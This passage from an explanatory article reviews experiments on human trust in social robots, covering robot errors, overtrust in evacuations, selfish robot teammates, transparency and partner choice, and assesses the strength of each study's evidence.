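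Trust fell sharply with both versions, and Pepper's influence on people's choices fell by more than half. The researchers also measured activity at the front of the brain and levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. When the expressive robot made mistakes, activity rose in regions that people use to judge others' intentions. The more closely two of these regions worked together, the higher the person's oxytocin, and higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust and less willingness to take the robot's advice. This pattern did not appear with the motionless robot. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that oxytocin here reflected vigilance towards a partner who had broken a social rule.

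It is less clear whether people lost more trust in the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell "faster and more dramatically". But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who include the study's lead author, write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust in both versions and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The chain from brain activity to trust is also a set of correlations from exploratory analyses with about 25 men in each group. These correlations fit the idea that people hold an expressive robot to social standards, but do not establish that expressiveness made the loss of trust larger.

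The mistakes always came in the third interaction, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the fall in trust. Topoglu and colleagues found what they call small support for the same pattern in further analyses with a varied order. All the participants were young men, and they met only one model of robot.

In the coin game, showing emotion may have had the opposite effect. After NICO kept the coins in round eight, the average amount that people entrusted to the neutral robot fell significantly, from 7.95 to 6.00, while the amount entrusted to the emotional robot did not fall significantly. Becker and colleagues infer that emotional robots may withstand a breach of trust better, but they do not report a test of whether the two drops differed. NICO also acknowledged what it had done, whereas Pepper kept making mistakes.

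Pepper made social mistakes, such as interrupting, so people had reason to judge them as bad manners whichever version of the robot they met. Topoglu and colleagues did not test whether people would also take a technical failure, like NAO's freeze in the Tangram game, more personally if the robot had just been gesturing and nodding.

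## When is trust in a robot misplaced?

A robot can gain trust by explaining a fault or speaking for its team, even if it gets no better at its task. Whether the extra trust is good depends on what the robot can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and other machines that people supervise, and its definitions also fit social robots.

They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as what the person then does, so someone can trust a machine and still be too busy to switch it on. Besides overtrust, they describe distrust, in which a person trusts a machine less than its abilities warrant. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted an automated navigation system and did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated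 controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit.

Suppose a robot gives advice on 100 decisions and is right about 70 of them. An expert who would get 80 right alone does worse by always following the robot, while a novice who would get 60 right alone does better. Calibrated trust means expecting the robot to be right about 70% of the time, but how often a person should follow it also depends on how well they would decide alone.

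Trust can also be misplaced when it matches a robot's average ability. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and "functional specificity" for how well it distinguishes one function of a machine from another. Suppose the same robot is right about 48 of 50 routine decisions but only 22 of 50 unusual ones, and the novice is right 60% of the time on both kinds. The novice would get 78 of the 100 decisions right by following the robot only on routine ones, compared with 70 for the robot alone and 60 for the novice alone.

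They advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also warn that a machine with a conversational manner may lead people to expect human qualities it lacks.

### Following a faulty robot

People sometimes go on obeying a robot that they no longer rate as trustworthy. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had 40 people visit a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a home robot met them instead. It worked properly with some visitors, but with others it carried out the wrong instruction and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then asked everyone to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it gave them to look up a recipe.

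Visitors rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on whether they could undo the effects of a request than on whether the robot had made mistakes.

This may not have been trust in the robot. In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the researchers sorted the visitors' explanations. Of the 40 visitors, 26 said they were just following instructions, and eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally act like that. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. People who assume that a university would not let them ruin a stranger's mail may comply with almost any request, whatever they think of the robot.

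In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead people to a conference room, then staged a fire by filling the hallway outside with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions in the emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a poorly performing robot might enter the wrong room and drive in circles before finding the right one. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes.

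Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because it was pointing to an exit at the back of the building and the marked exit lay through the smoke. Follow-up tests give better evidence of overtrust. In these, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. But only 16 of the study's 42 volunteers were left for all the follow-up tests.

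These findings are a problem for research that measures trust by questionnaire, as most of the Lisbon experiments do. Salem and colleagues found that people rated a faulty robot lower but complied with it just as much, so a fall in trust scores after a fault does not show that people would become more careful.

### A selfish robot with a body

The Hertfordshire and Georgia robots did their jobs badly, but a robot can also do its job well and work against the people around it. *The Dark Side of Embodiment* (Correia, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), which Paiva co-wrote, tested whether having a body changes how people judge such a robot.

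In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) used a collective risk dilemma, a game in which players must together contribute enough to a common goal or lose what they kept for themselves. Three players form a band and release an album in each of five rounds. Each player starts with one point of instrument skill and no marketing skill, and from the second round adds one point per round to either skill.

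Players cooperate by adding to their instrument skill. Each player rolls one six-sided die per instrument point, and the sum of everyone's dice is the album's value. The album succeeds if that value at least equals the total of two 20-sided dice, or of three from the fourth round on. After a success, each player takes either a fixed 3,000 or an amount that depends on a roll of one die per marketing point. After three failures, the game ends and everyone loses all their profits.

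A six-sided die averages 3.5 and a 20-sided die 10.5. By the fifth round, a player who always cooperates has five instrument dice and a player who never does has one. If a participant has one partner of each kind and always cooperates, the team rolls 11 dice, for an average of 38.5 against a market average of 31.5. If the participant never cooperates, the team rolls seven, for an average of 24.5. One free rider can therefore benefit from the others' cooperation, but with two the album will probably fail.

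In the experiment, the researchers secretly fixed the dice, so the team won or lost whatever the participant did. The participant's two partners were a prosocial agent, which always cooperated and finished last, and a selfish agent, which never cooperated and finished first. Seventy people played at an energy company with two EMYS robots, which spoke, looked at the players and showed emotions. Another 41 played online with agents that had no bodies and made the same remarks in silent speech bubbles.

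Correia and colleagues expected people to judge the selfish agent more harshly when it had a body, because earlier studies suggested that people follow social norms more closely around robots. But they found that people judged the selfish agent's competence less harshly when it had a body.

| Measure | With a body | Without a body | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent: competence (1–7) | 3.89 | 3.38 | 0.018 |
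| Selfish agent: warmth (1–7) | 3.22 | 3.17 | 0.864 |
| Prosocial agent: competence (1–7) | 4.79 | 6.28 | < 0.001 |
| Prosocial agent: warmth (1–7) | 4.16 | 4.70 | 0.044 |
| Would choose the prosocial agent again | 78.6% | 97.6% | 0.005 |
| Identification with the team (1–7) | 3.87 | 2.93 | < 0.001 |
| Participant's cooperative choices (out of 4) | 2.40 | 2.44 | 0.572 |

People rated the selfish agent half a point more competent when it had a body, but not significantly warmer. Having a body did not significantly change how much discomfort either agent caused. The prosocial agent's competence rating fell by three times as much as the selfish agent's rose, so the main effect of having a body was to narrow the gap between them. People still rated the selfish robot lower, and 55 of the 70 who met the robots would have chosen the prosocial one for another game.

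Participants rated their trust only in the team as a whole, and this rating did not differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.517). Every team had one helpful agent and one selfish one, so the rating could have stayed the same even if trust shifted from the helpful agent to the selfish one. The study therefore does not show that people trust a selfish robot more when it has a body. The closest evidence is that 15 of 70 people chose the selfish robot as a future partner, while only one of 41 chose the selfish agent without a body.

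Correia and colleagues suggest that people who met the robots judged their social behaviour as well as their play. Both robots behaved in the same neutral, sociable way, so judging them on this behaviour would make them seem more alike. The researchers warn that social presence could therefore mask selfish or even immoral decisions, and that future robots may act on the selfish intentions of an owner, such as a company.

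The warning is reasonable, but the experiment is weak support for it. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two settings, which also differed in voice, place, recruitment and the way people learned the rules. A reviewer of Correia and colleagues' submission called the confounds "striking" and asked why nobody in the laboratory had played without robots. The 70 people who met the robots are very probably the same 70 as in the group's 2019 study, which used the same game and the same pair of robots and also took place at an energy company.

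Filtering the online group could also have produced the main result by itself. The researchers removed 48 of the 89 people who played online because they failed attention checks, but kept all 70 people who met the robots. Attentive players are more likely to notice which agent is helping, so they would rate the two further apart whether or not the agents had bodies. Correia and colleagues reply that the groups were similar in age and gender and that online and laboratory samples usually give comparable results, but neither point addresses the removal of inattentive players from only one group.

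### Do people go by conduct or by manner?

Sometimes a robot's manner draws attention to its selfishness. In *Walk the Talk!*, Correia, Chandra and colleagues (2019) used the same game and had one of the two EMYS robots criticise participants who put their own profit first, with remarks such as "You could help more our team...". The critic was the prosocial robot for some participants and, for others, the selfish robot, which put its own profit first in every round.

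Among the 46 people in the analysis, the selfish robot caused more discomfort when it was the critic than when it was not (3.83 against 2.71 out of 7, p = 0.013). Being the critic did not significantly change how people saw the prosocial robot. So people noticed the selfish robot's hypocrisy, but it had no significant effect on how warm or competent the robot seemed, or on how often participants cooperated. After the first rebuke, 13 of 18 people cooperated when the prosocial robot gave it and 9 of 20 when the selfish robot did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

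This experiment did not measure trust. In the group's other 2019 study with this game, people's discomfort with the selfish robot predicted their trust in the team, but how competent they thought the robot was did not. If that holds more widely, trust in a mixed team may depend on how people feel about its worst member's conduct, which would be a better guide than manner alone.

A robot could also tell its teammates what it is going to do. In *Effects of Agents' Transparency on Teamwork*, Tulli, Correia and colleagues (2019) tried this online with pairs of virtual agents. Some agents announced their strategy and others mentioned only their next move. Participants then rated their trust in the group from 1 to 7.

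| Agents' strategy | Trust if they did not announce it | Trust if they announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.98 | 4.90 |
| Cooperate only after a failed album | 3.81 | 4.89 |
| Cooperate only if the participant does | 4.95 | 5.51 |

Tulli and colleagues expected transparency to increase trust, and they describe its effect as positive for the last two strategies. The first two rows look worse for calibration. When the agents did not announce their strategies, people trusted those that always helped about two points more than those that helped only after a failure. This difference disappeared when the agents announced their strategies. If trust should track how much a teammate will contribute, transparency removed a distinction that people had been making correctly. Transparency can still be partly defended, because an agent that states its rule is easier to predict, and a person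 can rely on it within those limits.

The evidence is too weak to settle this. The effect of transparency differed between strategies (p = 0.026), but trust did not change significantly for any single strategy. The group whose agents always cooperated without saying so had only six people. The reported group sizes add up to 69, although the analysis supposedly covered 80 people. The researchers also collected data for the announced and unannounced conditions separately.

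The group's study of partner choice better separates a robot's manner from its skill. In *"I Choose... YOU!" Membership Preferences in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Petisca and colleagues (2019) had 61 people play Sueca with two robots, Emys and Glin, that used the same program to choose their cards. Emys was competitive and told its partner "Don't disappoint me," while Glin was supportive and said "Play with confidence!"

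After playing against both robots, 38 people wanted Glin as a partner and 22 wanted Emys. After they had played three games with each as a partner, 35 preferred Glin and 25 preferred Emys, a split that could be chance. By then more competitive people tended to prefer Emys, and people tended to prefer the robot whose team had done better (p = 0.008). The link with team results was strong among those who had changed their minds and not significant among those who had not. To explain their final choice, 26 of the 35 who picked Glin mentioned its warmth or team spirit, while 21 of the 25 who picked Emys mentioned points or competitiveness.

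At first people chose a robot partner by its manner, and later partly by game results. Those results revealed almost nothing about the robots, because both had the same skill and a few games of Sueca depend heavily on the cards. Someone who switched to the winning robot was probably responding to luck or to the human players. People rated the robots' intelligence more accurately, giving Emys 4.40 and Glin 4.55 out of 6, with no significant difference. Choosing the friendlier or the more competitive of two equally good partners is not misplaced trust. It would be misplaced only if people preferred the manner of the worse player, which the experiment did not test.

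### Appropriate trust or greater trust?

The 2020 warning implies that a robot can make a better impression than it deserves. Neither the warning nor the papers on hypocrisy, transparency and partner choice state the general view that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than the most trust possible, so attributing that view to Paiva is an inference from her group's findings. Some of the papers lean towards treating more trust as better. Tulli and colleagues predicted "greater trust" without asking whether the agents deserved it, and *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams* calls group trust crucial to teamwork and discusses behaviours that increase it.

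The findings still give designers a reason to care whether people's trust matches how reliable a robot is. A robot's manner raised trust in the Sueca experiment on group-based emotions, and in the 2020 experiment it may have made selfish and helpful partners look more alike. A designer who aimed only for high ratings could get them through the robot's manner without helping people decide when to rely on the robot.

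The Tangram robot, which won back some trust by blaming its speech module, is a harder case. If a robot's speech has failed but its puzzle skill is intact, the explanation is useful because the person learns which function failed and can keep trusting the other. If the robot instead froze because it could not work out where the next piece went, the same explanation would be misleading, and the trust it restored would be overtrust. Participants cannot tell these cases apart, so the explanation could raise their trust scores equally in both. The cause the Tangram robot gave was fictional, so the higher score cannot show that trust became more accurate.

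Robinette and colleagues, by contrast, wanted fault messages to make people trust a robot less in a fire. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2016) reports their conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning".

Advocates of greater trust can argue that people often trust robots too little. The robot in the first Sueca experiment played reasonably well, yet people trusted it less than they trusted human strangers. Salem and colleagues point out that a patient who doubts a home robot may ignore its reminder to take medicine. Lee and See note that distrust can also sustain itself, because people stop using a machine they distrust and so never see it do well. People who trust a machine too much at least see evidence of their mistake when it fails, though in a fire or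 a hospital that evidence may come too late.

This argument justifies raising trust in a robot only when the robot deserves more of it. Lee and See recommend showing people how a machine has performed and in which situations. Such a record would increase trust in a capable robot that people avoid and lower trust in a Tangram robot that kept freezing.
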